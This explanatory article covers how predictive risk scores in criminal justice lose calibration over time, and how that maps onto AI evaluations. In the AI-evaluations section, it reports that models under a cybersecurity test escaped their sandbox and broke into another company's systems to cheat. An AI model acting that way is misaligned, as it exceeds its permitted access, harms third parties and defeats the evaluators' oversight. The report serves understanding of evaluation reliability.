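# How fast predictive risk assessments go stale, and what that implies for AI evaluations

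## What a risk score claims and what in it can go out of date

A criminal justice risk instrument is a fixed set of items and weights used to score a person's chance of some later event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. The items are facts about the person, such as age, past convictions and past missed hearings, and the weights are the points each fact adds. Developers choose both by checking which facts went along with the event in old case files, then leave them unchanged. A clerk can then score new people by hand.

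American agencies use these instruments at almost every stage of a case. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*, a US Justice Department primer, courts consult them before trial, prisons use them to assign programmes, and probation and parole departments use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. Courts also use them in sentencing. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, a journalistic explainer, describes the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to at least six years in prison after a commercial instrument named COMPAS rated him high risk. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning that the score was one piece of information among many.

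### From items to a rate

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a useful example because its scoring tables are public. Courts use it before trial to predict three outcomes from nine items: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Only four of the items count towards the score for a missed court date, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives their weights. A charge already pending at the time of arrest adds 1 point. Having any earlier conviction adds 1. One missed hearing in the past two years adds 2, and two or more add 4. Having missed a hearing longer ago than that adds 1. The total runs from 0 to 7, and a table converts it to a scale from 1 to 6.

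For example, police arrest a man while another charge against him is pending. He has one old conviction, and he missed one hearing last year. The pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 2. The total of 4 points converts to a score of 4.

A score of 4 becomes a prediction only when somebody looks up what happened to earlier people who scored 4. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) did this with 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. Of the 1,200 defendants with a score of 4, 63.3% appeared in court, so 36.7% did not. The share who appeared was 90.0% at a score of 1 and 48.5% at a score of 6. A table that gives the rate of the event (or the rank in the population) for each score is called the instrument's norms. By New Mexico's norms, the man's 4 means about a 37% chance of not appearing in court.

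Experts' guides differ on whether that 37% is *his* chance. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, state that such a tool gives no actual probability for a single person, only the pattern among similar people. The Bureau of Justice Assistance treats "80% of people like this reoffend" and "this person has an 80% chance" as interchangeable. The dispute matters little for how predictions age, because on either reading the number comes from people who went through the courts earlier, and its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the person now before the judge.

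A risk score has no meaning without its norms. For example, the US federal courts' pretrial instrument sorts people into five levels. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20% of people at level 5 get a new charge while on release, though a judge might well assume that someone at that level is nearly certain to offend.

Norms from one place also may not hold in another. In Multnomah County, Oregon, with the same items and weights, Lovins and Magnuson found that 14.5% of people in the lowest group missed court, compared with 10.0% in New Mexico. In the highest group, 43.2% did, compared with 51.5% in New Mexico. Some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, since the Oregon study mixes misdemeanours with felonies and counts a missed date only if the court issued a warrant. Still, an Oregon court that used New Mexico's table would expect too few missed dates in its lowest group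 and too many in its highest. A court that keeps its own table for too long runs the same risk, because rates can also change over time.

### Ranking people and getting the rate right

A prediction can be good in two ways, and they come apart.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank people who have the event above people who do not. Researchers usually report it as the area under the curve (AUC). For a score that predicts missed court dates, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people.

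A risk score is well calibrated if the predicted rate of the event equals the observed rate. One measure of calibration is the number of events expected from the norms divided by the number observed. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 2 means the expected number was twice the observed number.

Calibration depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the event is in the whole group assessed, while discrimination hardly depends on it. Suppose an instrument puts 500 people in a low group and 500 in a high group, with predicted rates of 10% and 40%. When the norms are new, both predictions are right. Then crime falls, and the true rates halve to 5% and 20%. Both predictions are now twice the true rate, but the high group's rate is still four times the low group's.

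| | Low group | High group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Events when the norms are new | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Events after the fall | 25 | 100 | 125 |

Using the norms, the court still expects 250 events, but 125 happen. The ratio of expected to observed events is 2, both overall and in each group, so the norms are very poorly calibrated.

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one person with the event and one without, that the scores put in the right order, with ties counting half. When the norms are new, 250 people have the event and 750 don't, which makes 250 × 750 = 187,500 pairs. The order is right in the 200 × 450 = 90,000 pairs where the person with the event is in the high group and the other is in the low group. It is backwards in 50 × 300 = 15,000 pairs. The other 82,500 are ties, which add 41,250. So the AUC is (90,000 + 41,250) / 187,500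 = 0.70.

After the fall there are 125 × 875 = 109,375 pairs. The scores order 100 × 475 = 47,500 of them correctly and 25 × 400 = 10,000 wrongly. The other 51,875 are ties, which each count as half. The AUC is (47,500 + 25,937.5) / 109,375 = 0.67.

The small drop occurs because more members of the high group now avoid the event. The group still accounts for 80% of the events, but its share of the people without the event has risen from 40% to 46%, so people with and without the event are slightly harder to tell apart.

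In Lovins and Magnuson's guide to interpreting AUCs, 0.70 and 0.67 both count as "moderate" evidence, so anyone who judged this instrument by its AUC alone would pass it. But a court that detains anyone with a predicted risk above 30% would go on detaining 500 people whose actual rate is 20%.

Published studies have found something similar. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a falling event rate and compared repeatedly updated models with one left unchanged. Average discrimination was about the same for all of them, but the unchanged model's calibration worsened at every step. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found that 35.0% of defendants missed court in one district and 21.1% in the other, yet the AUCs were 0.704 and 0.700. Part of that gap exists because defendants in the first district had higher scores. But their average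 was only about half a step higher, and each step on the score corresponds to about eight percentage points, so the difference in scores explains roughly four of the fourteen points. Much of the rest is probably because defendants with the same score missed court at different rates in the two districts.

Researchers mostly don't check calibration. Of the 36 validation studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, two reported it. Both concerned the Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences. In the larger study, the expected number of reoffenders was 1.90 times the observed number, nearly the factor of two in the invented case. The other study put the ratio at 1.30, with a margin of error wide enough to include perfect calibration. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, found one study in 50 that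 reported calibration. Most of the evidence is therefore about how well the tools rank people by risk, which a falling base rate barely affects.

Drift is a change over time in the base rate, or in how the predictors relate to the outcome, that makes an old prediction wrong. It has occurred often in medicine. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, which quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes improved so fast.

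### Three things that age

"The risk assessment is out of date" can mean three different things, and each has its own repair.

It can mean that the assessment of one subject is old. Suppose that two years pass for the man with the score of 4, the court disposes of his pending charge, and he misses no more hearings. His pending-charge point disappears, and his missed hearing, now more than two years old, is worth 1 point instead of 2. He now has 2 points, which convert to a score of 3, and under New Mexico's norms his chance of missing court is 27% instead of 37%. The instrument and the norms haven't changed, so he only needs to be reassessed, by filling in the form again with current facts. The Bureau of Justice Assistance advises agencies to do this as people's circumstances change. Its advice is mainly about "dynamic" items such as delinquent friends, but the example shows that a score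 based entirely on court records can change too.

The norms may instead be old, as in the case of the 1,000 people. The repair is to renorm the instrument by replacing the table with one from newer data and leaving the items and weights alone. In that case, halving both predicted rates would be enough. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* reports a real case of renorming. The researchers took OxRec, a tool built from Swedish data, and adjusted its predicted rates for England before testing it on 1,770 people leaving prison there. The adjusted version predicted violent reoffending well over both one year and two.

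Finally, the instrument itself may be out of date because its items no longer relate to the outcome as they once did. Evidence from New Mexico hints at how much an item's predictive value can vary between places. Severson and colleagues recall that their 2024 study of Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, found almost no correlation between the PSA's age items and new arrests. In the two districts they examined in 2025, age at arrest was the strongest predictor of new arrests. The two studies measured importance in different ways, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks, but a weight that suits one place can evidently be useless in another. A new table of rates can't fix an item that no longer predicts the outcome. Somebody has to rebuild the instrument by re-estimating the weights, dropping items or adding new ones.

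Revalidation, which means testing the instrument on new cases to see whether its predictions still match outcomes, helps show which repair is due. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction, sets out medical statisticians' rule of thumb for choosing one. The rule is to adjust the rates if the ranking holds but the rates are off, and to estimate the weights again if the links between predictors and outcome have changed substantially. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats a warning to measure performance in the new data before changing anything.

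The wrong repair can be worse than none, because it makes the instrument look maintained. A court could rescore all 1,000 people in the example every month, and the predicted rate for each new score would still be twice the actual rate. If the instrument's items no longer predict the outcome, renorming would produce an accurate table, but the rate would be nearly the same for every score, so the table wouldn't help a judge tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

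### The same parts in tests of AI models

AI developers and government institutes run two broad kinds of test on new models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that a model can fail either test and pass the other. A perfectly obedient model may help a malicious user, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage. A model can also have both problems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another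 company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test.

The result for one model corresponds to the assessment of one person. It describes that model with the prompts and tools the testers gave it. If the developer trains the model further or connects it to better tools, the result goes out of date, just as a defendant's score does after a new conviction. Running the test again corrects this.

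The test suite corresponds to the instrument. It loses discrimination, in the sense above, once every new model gets nearly everything right, because its scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes developers responding with harder variants or new tasks, which amounts to rebuilding the suite.

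What corresponds to the norms is the inference from a test result to a risk in the world. For an alignment evaluation, it is the step from how a model behaves under test to how it will behave in use. For dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Model Forum describes developers working out with outside experts how an attack might unfold, and then looking for bottlenecks, meaning skills whose absence stops most would-be attackers. If skill in the laboratory is such a bottleneck, a model that cannot teach it leaves the barrier standing, however well it answers biology questions. Two results that CSIS reports show how much hangs on this step. With a frontier model's help, non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants doing actual laboratory work, access to AI made no significant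 difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. Someone who read the protocol result as a measure of the danger would have overrated it. (The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is itself an ageing result.)

This inference can go out of date even if the model and the test suite don't change. If a material becomes easier to buy, or a cheap machine replaces a difficult manual skill, the same test score means a larger risk. The error can also spread to other models. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common shortcut in which a developer clears a new model by showing that it scores below an older one already judged safe to release. If the judgement about the older model goes out of date, so does the clearance of every model compared against it.

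The 37% for a score of 4 is based on a count of how many of 1,200 defendants came to court. But the inference from an AI test to a catastrophe rests mostly on expert judgement, with no comparable count of outcomes to check it against.

The three parts may go out of date at different speeds. A new charge can make one defendant's score out of date within hours without affecting the norms, so a single expiry date for the whole assessment or evaluation will be too late for one part or too early for another. Courts and AI developers need to know how long they can rely on each part before someone has to redo it.

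## How prediction fails between one generation and the next

Cohort bias is the systematic error that comes from applying a model built on people born in one period to people born in another. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) named and measured this error in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*. They trained models on Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988 and used them to predict arrests among Chicagoans born in the mid-1990s. The models overestimated the chance of arrest by up to 89%.

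Three of the four researchers, Neil, Sampson and Nagin, had already found in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021) that people born as little as ten years apart had very different arrest histories. They warned that an algorithm trained on one group might misjudge the next. The 2023 study tested this directly and found both kinds of drift. The base rate fell, and the relationship between some items and the outcome changed.

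### Two groups of Chicago children

Many long-term studies of crime follow children of about the same age. If arrests in such a group fall, researchers can't easily tell whether its members are growing out of crime or the world around them is changing. The Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, which began in the mid-1990s, enrolled children of different ages, from newborns to 18-year-olds. Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist who helped launch it, recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) that the team had no idea violence was about to plummet. The youngest children therefore grew up in a much safer city than the oldest had.

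Montana and colleagues used 1,057 participants who were 0, 9, 12 or 15 years old at the start. The infants formed the younger group, and the other three ages together formed the older one. Members of different groups were 6 to 17 years apart in age. The outcome was whether a person was arrested at least once in Illinois between the ages of 17 and 24.

The researchers tried two lists of predictors. The shorter one contained classic risk factors: sex, race or ethnicity, self-control in adolescence, family poverty (whether the family received welfare), and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. The longer one had 35 items and added predictors such as household income, aggression and the neighbourhood's rate of violent crime. Items that can change during childhood were measured at roughly the same ages in both groups.

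They also tried four statistical methods. Logistic regression adds up weighted items and converts the total into a probability. Lasso and ridge regression do the same but pull the weights towards zero to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A random forest combines many decision trees and can pick up complicated interactions between items. All four methods overpredicted for the younger group with both lists, so the problem isn't specific to one method.

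### How far the predictions missed

The main results come from two of these models, both trained on the older group only.

| Model | Tested on | Calibration slope | Overprediction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic risk factors, logistic regression | Older group | 0.97 | 3% | 0.726 |
| | Younger group | 0.53 | 89% | 0.669 |
| All 35 items, lasso | Older group | 0.99 | 1% | 0.730 |
| | Younger group | 0.64 | 56% | 0.712 |

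To get a calibration slope, the researchers plotted each person's outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) against the predicted probability and fitted a straight line through the origin. Multiplying a prediction by the slope gives the observed rate, so a slope of 1 means the two match. With a slope of 0.53, people with a predicted 40% chance of arrest have an actual arrest rate of about 0.53 × 40 = 21.2%. The prediction is 40 / 21.2 = 1.89 times the actual rate, or 89% too high. For the larger model, the ratio is 1 / 0.64 = 1.56, or 56% too high.

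It is tempting to read 0.53 as a 47% error. But 47% is how far the truth falls below the prediction, and 89% is how far the prediction rises above the truth. Both describe the same line. The figure is also an average in which people with high predicted risks count for more, so it needn't hold for every person. (Sampson's own summaries of this work give the overprediction sometimes as "more than 50 percent" and sometimes as nearly 90%, which matches the two models.)

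The AUCs fell much less, and both of the younger group's values are typical of sentencing tools. A lower base rate can slightly reduce the AUC by itself, so the drop doesn't prove that the ranking became less accurate.

Montana and colleagues therefore also checked the ranking by training new models on the younger group and comparing which people the old and new models placed in the riskiest quarter. Across eight comparisons, using four methods with two lists of items each, the overlap averaged 53% and ranged from 44% to 64%. Two randomly chosen quarters of the group would overlap by about 25%. A youth programme with places for the riskiest quarter would have given nearly half its places to different people if it had used an up-to-date model.

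Part of that disagreement might come from the choice of method. To check, the researchers compared the methods and lists within the older cohort, where the overlap was much higher, between 65% and 98%. They concluded that the change between cohorts explains the poor match. But the check is a little too favourable to that conclusion, because all its models were trained on the same people and so had the same sampling error, whereas the old and new models were trained on different people. Two models trained on separate random halves of one cohort would also disagree somewhat. Social change probably accounts for much of the mismatch, but not all of it.

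### Why a new base rate is not enough

If arrest had simply become rarer for everyone alike, a developer could fix the old model with one number. Logistic regression has this form, where *p* is a person's chance of arrest:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = intercept + weight₁ × item₁ + weight₂ × item₂ + …

The intercept sets the general level of risk. A uniform change in the odds of arrest would move the intercept but not the weights.

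The researchers refitted the smaller model on the younger group and compared the two sets of numbers. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had really changed.

| | Older group | Younger group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.770 | −1.696 | under 0.001 |
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.84 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.88 |
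| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.07 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed caregiver | −0.097 | 0.453 | 0.002 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |

The intercept fell from −0.770 to −1.696, which lowers the chance of arrest from 31.6% to 15.5% for somebody with a value of zero on every item. Some of the weights also changed, and the weight on the immigrant item went from −0.498 to 0.453. For somebody with a value of one on that item and zero on the rest, the old model's total is −0.770 − 0.498 = −1.268, a 22.0% chance of arrest. The new model's total is −1.696 + 0.453 = −1.243, a 22.4% chance. The old prediction was still about right for this person because the two changes nearly cancelled out.

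Suppose a developer corrects only the intercept. The total for the same person becomes −1.696 − 0.498 = −2.194, and the predicted chance falls to 10.0%, less than half the 22.4% that the new model gives. The correction fixes the first person's prediction but makes the second person's too low. This is why Montana and colleagues conclude that correcting cohort bias takes more than adjusting for the overall trend in crime.

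The weights in the table almost certainly shifted as a whole. If none of the model's ten items had really changed, we would expect an average of 0.5 items to show a difference with a probability below 0.05. Three did, all with probabilities below 0.01. The evidence about any single item is weaker. Family poverty changed sign, but a difference of that size could well be chance, and Montana and colleagues note that other versions of the model show shifts in other items. A developer therefore can't use the table to identify which items to distrust next time.

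Low self-control raised the odds of arrest by about the same factor in each generation, with its weight moving only from 0.300 to 0.325, but the arrest rate at a given level of self-control changed. *Marked by Time* (Sampson, 2026), a book on the Chicago project, reports that people from the 1980s cohorts with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people from the 1990s cohort with low self-control. Sampson takes this as evidence that the trait's meaning changed. It did in the sense that a court that knew only that a young man had poor self-control would have had to expect a different arrest rate in each generation. A developer could keep that item and correct the level of risk, which would not work for an item whose relationship to arrest had reversed.

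### Criminal records, race and drug arrests

Adding recent arrests to the models reduced the overprediction but did not eliminate it. The models had used mostly childhood circumstances, while real instruments rely heavily on criminal history. A recent arrest record might correct the error because it reflects how a person has fared in the new conditions. Montana and colleagues tested this by adding whether a person was arrested at 17 or 18 and then predicting arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes rose to 0.60 and 0.74, so the models still overpredicted by 67% and 35%. Results were similar when they added arrests from 17 to 21 and predicted arrests from 22 to 24, which is closer to everyday practice, and when they added juvenile arrests from 10 to 16.

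The old models overpredicted arrests even among the high-risk people whom courts and prevention programmes care most about. This was true both of people with very low self-control and of the quarter with the highest predicted risk. The fall in arrests was therefore not limited to people who were never at much risk.

The error also appeared in every racial group studied. For the smaller model, the slopes in the younger group were 0.45 for white and other participants, 0.60 for Black participants and 0.49 for Latino participants. In the older group, the slopes were all between 0.95 and 1. Cohort bias is therefore separate from racial bias, but it can worsen racial inequality if inflated scores lead courts to detain more people from groups that already have more contact with the police.

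Finally, Chicago's police made far fewer drug arrests over the period, but this does not explain the results, which were nearly identical when the researchers left drug arrests out. The 2021 study by Neil and colleagues suggests a reason. The difference in drug arrests was concentrated in a small group of people with very many arrests. Between ages 17 and 24, those in the older cohorts averaged 3.66 drug arrests each, and those in the younger cohort 1.27. These people also had many other arrests, so most of them would still count as arrested with the drug cases removed, and a yes-or-no outcome would hardly change.

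### What changed between the cohorts

*The Birth Lottery of History* (Neil and Sampson, 2021), which followed the same Chicagoans up to 2018, found that the older cohorts' chances of arrest were 96% higher than the youngest cohort's. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Best predictor of arrest rates?* (2021), about 70% of children from disadvantaged families born in the 1980s had been arrested by their mid-twenties, compared with about a quarter of those born in the mid-1990s.

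The gap in arrests between older and younger cohorts widened after adjusting for differences between the children, so those differences did not produce it. Neil and colleagues sorted participants into groups by how often police arrested them at each age. Before any adjustment, the older cohorts had 3.0 times the younger cohorts' odds of belonging to the middle group, with a moderate number of arrests, rather than the group with almost none. Adjusting for self-control, welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant generation raised that to 4.2 times, and adding 19 more risk factors raised it to 5.1.

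Neil and Sampson estimate that changes in policing explain about half of the difference and changes in behaviour roughly the other half. The split varies by type of offence. Sampson argues in *What We Get Wrong About Crime, Character, and Responsibility* that arrests for violence and property crime fell mainly because people committed fewer such offences. Policing seems to have mattered more for drug arrests. Chicago's drug arrests fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021, according to the Harvard Gazette interview (Sampson elsewhere puts the fall at about 90%), while drug use stayed flat.

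These two causes mean different things for a risk score. If people commit fewer crimes, a high score from an old model exaggerates the danger they pose. If police stop arresting people for smoking cannabis, the old score exaggerates smokers' chance of arrest, though their behaviour may not have changed. A court that treats predicted arrest as a measure of dangerousness can't tell from the arrest rate alone which change has occurred.

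Nobody has established why behaviour changed. Sampson's possible explanations include urban revitalisation, immigration, the growth of community organisations, electronic surveillance, less unsupervised time among teenagers and a steep fall in exposure to lead. These are plausible, and several are supported by research, but the prediction study did not separate their effects. Montana and colleagues added census figures for each participant's neighbourhood at ages 9, 13 and 17, such as the poverty rate and the share of homes with children, but this made no difference to the bias. A developer therefore could not have captured the change with a few standard neighbourhood statistics.

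The book also gives a reason to doubt that old predictions will always be too high. The youngest cohort reached its late teens and early twenties around the surges in gun killings of 2016 and 2021. By their mid-twenties, its members had suffered gun violence at rates similar to those of people born in the 1980s, even though they had grown up with fewer arrests and less violence around them. The gap in arrests between the generations remained wide. Montana and colleagues report, however, that many of the downward trends in arrests have since levelled off or reversed. A model trained on the mid-1990s cohort could therefore underpredict for a later one.

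Sampson goes further in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026) and argues that inflated predictions can partly come true. A young man whom a score wrongly marks as dangerous may lose a job or a flat, or stay in jail before trial, and these losses might push him towards crime. Participants with a teenage arrest were 25% less likely to graduate from a four-year college, which gives some indirect support for the first step, but this is only a correlation. The researchers built the prediction models afterwards, so the models did not affect anyone's life and the study cannot show whether the trap exists.

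### From the general population to people already convicted

The Chicago participants were a sample of the city's children, most of whom had few or no arrests. Courts and parole boards mostly use risk instruments on people the police have already arrested, and the error may not be as large among them.

The earlier figures from Neil and colleagues show why. They estimated that 21% of the older cohorts belonged to the middle group and 4.9% to the group with the most arrests. In the younger cohort, the shares were 8.6% and 3.7%. The middle group therefore shrank by more than half, while the top group shrank by about a quarter. Excluding people with almost no arrests, the top group makes up 19% of the older cohorts but 30% of the younger one.

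When each group's average number of arrests is weighted by its size, people in the middle and top groups combined averaged about 4.0 arrests each between ages 17 and 24 in the older cohorts, and about 4.2 in the younger cohort. Across the whole sample, arrests per person at those ages fell by nearly half, from 1.156 in the older cohorts to 0.614 in the younger one. The overall fall therefore came largely from fewer people getting into trouble at all.

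This arithmetic is rough because the top group contained only about 48 people and the researchers assigned everyone to groups with hindsight, using the same arrests. Sampson also reports evidence against it in the book, where the overprediction also appeared among participants with a juvenile arrest. An instrument for convicted people might have much less cohort bias than the Chicago models, or nearly as much.

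Montana and colleagues call for tests on people with arrest or conviction records, but no one seems to have published one that compares birth cohorts in the same way. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), a survey of bias in machine learning, gives an example from reoffending data. After Washington State passed a law that introduced a new prediction tool, reoffending rates changed noticeably, and the older records used to build the tool were a poor basis for predicting reoffending afterward. Because that change followed a new law, it is weak evidence about differences between birth cohorts.

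The evidence also comes from one city, Chicago, during an unusually steep fall in crime. Arrests declined in most of America during the 1990s, but the error might be much smaller in a place with steadier crime rates.

### How fast the error grows

*Risk Decay* (2020), an article from the International Corrections and Prisons Association, proposes that risk instruments have something like a half-life. The Chicago study's 89% error isn't enough to calculate one, because the study compares only two groups. If the error had grown steadily over 17 years, the widest gap between participants, it would have grown by about 4% a year. Over 6 years, the narrowest gap, the rate would be about 11%. But there is no evidence that the growth was steady, and most of the error might have appeared within a few years as policing changed, with little before or after.

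Montana and colleagues do not specify how often an instrument needs updating, but they note that gaps of ten or fifteen years are common, and that New York City used one pretrial tool unchanged from 2003 to 2020. They suggest giving recent cases more weight when training a model, and finding better measures of the social changes that affect a whole generation. Sampson also thinks updating is necessary but not enough, since a model must allow for changes in how each risk factor relates to later behaviour.

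Even constant updating would leave a gap when the outcome takes years to observe, as it does in the Chicago study. Researchers have to wait until someone is at least 24 to know whether that person was arrested between 17 and 24. A model for today's 17-year-olds can therefore be trained on the full outcome only for people at least seven years older, which is already within the range of age gaps in that study. A tool that predicts missed court dates over the next few months can be trained on far more recent cases.

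## How the same score comes to mean a different risk

Static-99 predicts whether a man with a sexual conviction will be caught for another sexual offence. Static-99 and its revised version are the most widely used tools of their kind in the world, according to a statement that one of the tool's developers made to a US court (Hanson, 2023, *Declaration of R. Karl Hanson*). Since 1999 the developers have updated Static-99's norms several times but have changed the weighting of only one of its ten items, so most of the change in what a score means has come from the norms.

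### The norms of 1999

In *Static 99*, Hanson and Thornton (1999) merged two older scales into one. A man gets a point for each of several facts in his records, such as a male victim, a victim who was a stranger, or being under 25 on release. Earlier sexual offences can add up to three points, and the total runs from 0 to 12. They put the year in the name because they saw the tool as "this year's version of a work in progress".

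The first norms came from 1,086 men in three groups: men released from a maximum-security prison in Ontario between 1958 and 1974, patients at a secure psychiatric hospital in Montreal between 1978 and 1993, and men released from prison in England and Wales in 1979 after a sexual offence. Within five years, 9% of the men who scored 2 and 37% of those who scored 6 had been convicted of a new sexual offence. The three groups reoffended at similar rates, and Hanson and Thornton thought this similarity across countries and decades justified some confidence in the estimates.

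That confidence lasted about ten years. Abbott and Franklin, two psychologists critical of the tool, compiled a timeline of its changes. In 2007 Leslie Helmus, then a student working with Hanson, reported that people in recent samples reoffended far less than those in the original ones. By early 2009 the developers acknowledged that newer studies were not reproducing the old rates.

An independent study supported the correction. *Field validity of the STATIC-99 and MnSOST-R among sex offenders* (Boccaccini, Murrie and colleagues, 2009) followed 1,928 men whom Texas had screened for civil commitment, which means detention in a secure institution after a prison sentence ends. Over an average of 4.8 years, police arrested 3.2% of them for a new sexual offence. The arrest rates for each score were much closer to the developers' 2009 norms than to the old ones.

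### Static-99R and the halving of the rates

In September 2009 the developers released Static-99R, with new norms and new weights for age. The original tool added a point for men under 25 and made no distinction among older men, although reoffending keeps falling through middle age and beyond. Static-99R adds a point for men under 35, makes no adjustment for those aged 35 to 39, and subtracts one point for those aged 40 to 59 and three for those 60 or older.

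*Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders*, the report that introduced these weights, used data on 8,390 men from 24 samples. It found that the new weights barely improved the ranking but fitted the reoffending rates of older men much better. The ranking probably changed so little because there are few older men. In an international sample that Hanson cites, only 131 of 4,673 were over 60.

The difference is large for those few. A 62-year-old man who scores 5 on Static-99 scores 2 on Static-99R with the same record. The 1999 norms put his chance of a new sexual conviction within five years at 33%, while the 2021 norms put his chance of a new charge or conviction at 4.6%.

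Men aged 35 to 39 get the same score from both versions, so the norms can be compared directly. The table gives five-year rates. A routine sample includes nearly everyone in a correctional system, while a high-risk sample consists of men whom officials had already identified as especially risky or in need of treatment.

| Norms | Score 2 | Score 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 9% | 37% |
| 2016, routine samples | 5.6% | 20.5% |
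| 2021, routine samples | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| 2016, high-risk samples | 11.3% | 25.7% |

By 2021 the predicted rate at both scores had fallen to about half its 1999 level. The real fall may be slightly larger, because the 1999 norms counted only convictions, while many later samples also counted charges.

Some of the fall comes from the choice of samples. Two of the three original groups came from high-security institutions, and men held there may well reoffend more often than others with the same score. But selection can't explain all of it. The English group included everyone released in 1979 after a sexual offence, and its members reoffended at about the same rate as the two Canadian groups. Even the modern high-risk norms give 25.7% at a score of 6, well below the original 37%.

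### What a fall in the base rate looks like

The change from 2016 to 2021 is easier to interpret because both tables use the same items and weights. The rate changed by 1.0 percentage point at a score of 2 and by 2.9 points at a score of 6. But both tables come from logistic regression, which works in log-odds. For a rate of 5.6%, the odds are 0.056 / 0.944 = 0.0593, and the natural logarithm of that is −2.82. The other three rates convert the same way.

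| | 2016 | 2021 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 2 | −2.82 | −3.03 | 0.21 |
| Score 6 | −1.36 | −1.54 | 0.19 |

The two falls are equal, as far as we can tell from rates rounded to a tenth of a percentage point. We would expect this if only the base rate changed. The odds of reoffending dropped by a little under a fifth at both scores, which is a fall of about 0.2 in the log-odds. Each extra point on the score still raised the log-odds by about 0.37, as it had in 2016, so the update had about the same effect as taking half a point off everyone's score.

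Lee and Hanson, who made the 2021 update, found the same pattern when they compared their 12 samples. According to Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?*, which summarises the study, the base rate differed between samples by more than chance would explain, but the effect of an extra point did not.

This contrasts with the Chicago models, in which the weights of some items changed between generations. The Static-99R comparison could miss such changes, however, because it uses only the total score. If one item had become a worse predictor and another a better one, the effect of an extra point might have stayed at 0.37, and neither table would show the change.

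The tool's ranking of offenders has mostly held up since 1999. Hanson and Thornton found an AUC of 0.71, and *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the official guide to interpreting scores, gives an average of 0.70. But in Texas, Boccaccini and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.60 for new sexual arrests. Age at release alone did slightly better, at 0.64, even though the tool already had an age item. That fits the developers' conclusion that the original version gave age too little weight.

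### Why the fall is not a yearly rate

A fall of 0.2 in five years lowers the odds by about 4% a year. From 1999 to 2016 the odds fell at a similar rate, about 3% a year at a score of 2 and 5% at a score of 6. But there are several reasons not to trust 4% a year as the rate at which the norms go out of date.

First, the people in the tables changed. For the 2021 tables, Lee and Hanson updated one California sample and added two new samples, one from California and one from New Jersey. The routine group grew from 4,325 men to 7,244, so at least two-fifths of the men in the new table were not in the old one. If men in those two states are caught for new offences less often than men in Canada or Europe, the predicted rates would have fallen even if nothing had changed over time.

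The publication years are also a poor guide to when the men left prison. The 2021 norms still include a group of Canadians released between 1976 and 1994.

The predicted five-year reoffending rate for a score of 4 rose by about a quarter and then fell. It was 8.7% in the 2009 routine norms, about 11.0% in the 2016 norms (estimated as the midpoint in log-odds between the rates for scores of 2 and 6), and 9.2% in the 2021 norms. The developers enlarged the routine group by 80% between the 2009 and 2016 norms, which is a likelier explanation than a rise in reoffending followed by a fall.

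Two samples of ordinary Canadian federal prisoners in *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* show how much such groups can differ. Of the men released between 1976 and 1994, 3.7% reoffended sexually within five years, compared with 9.2% of those released between 1995 and 2004, even though the later group's average score was lower. Some of the gap may be because the researchers counted only convictions in the older sample and charges in the newer one. Still, ageing norms would lead us to expect a lower rate in the newer sample.

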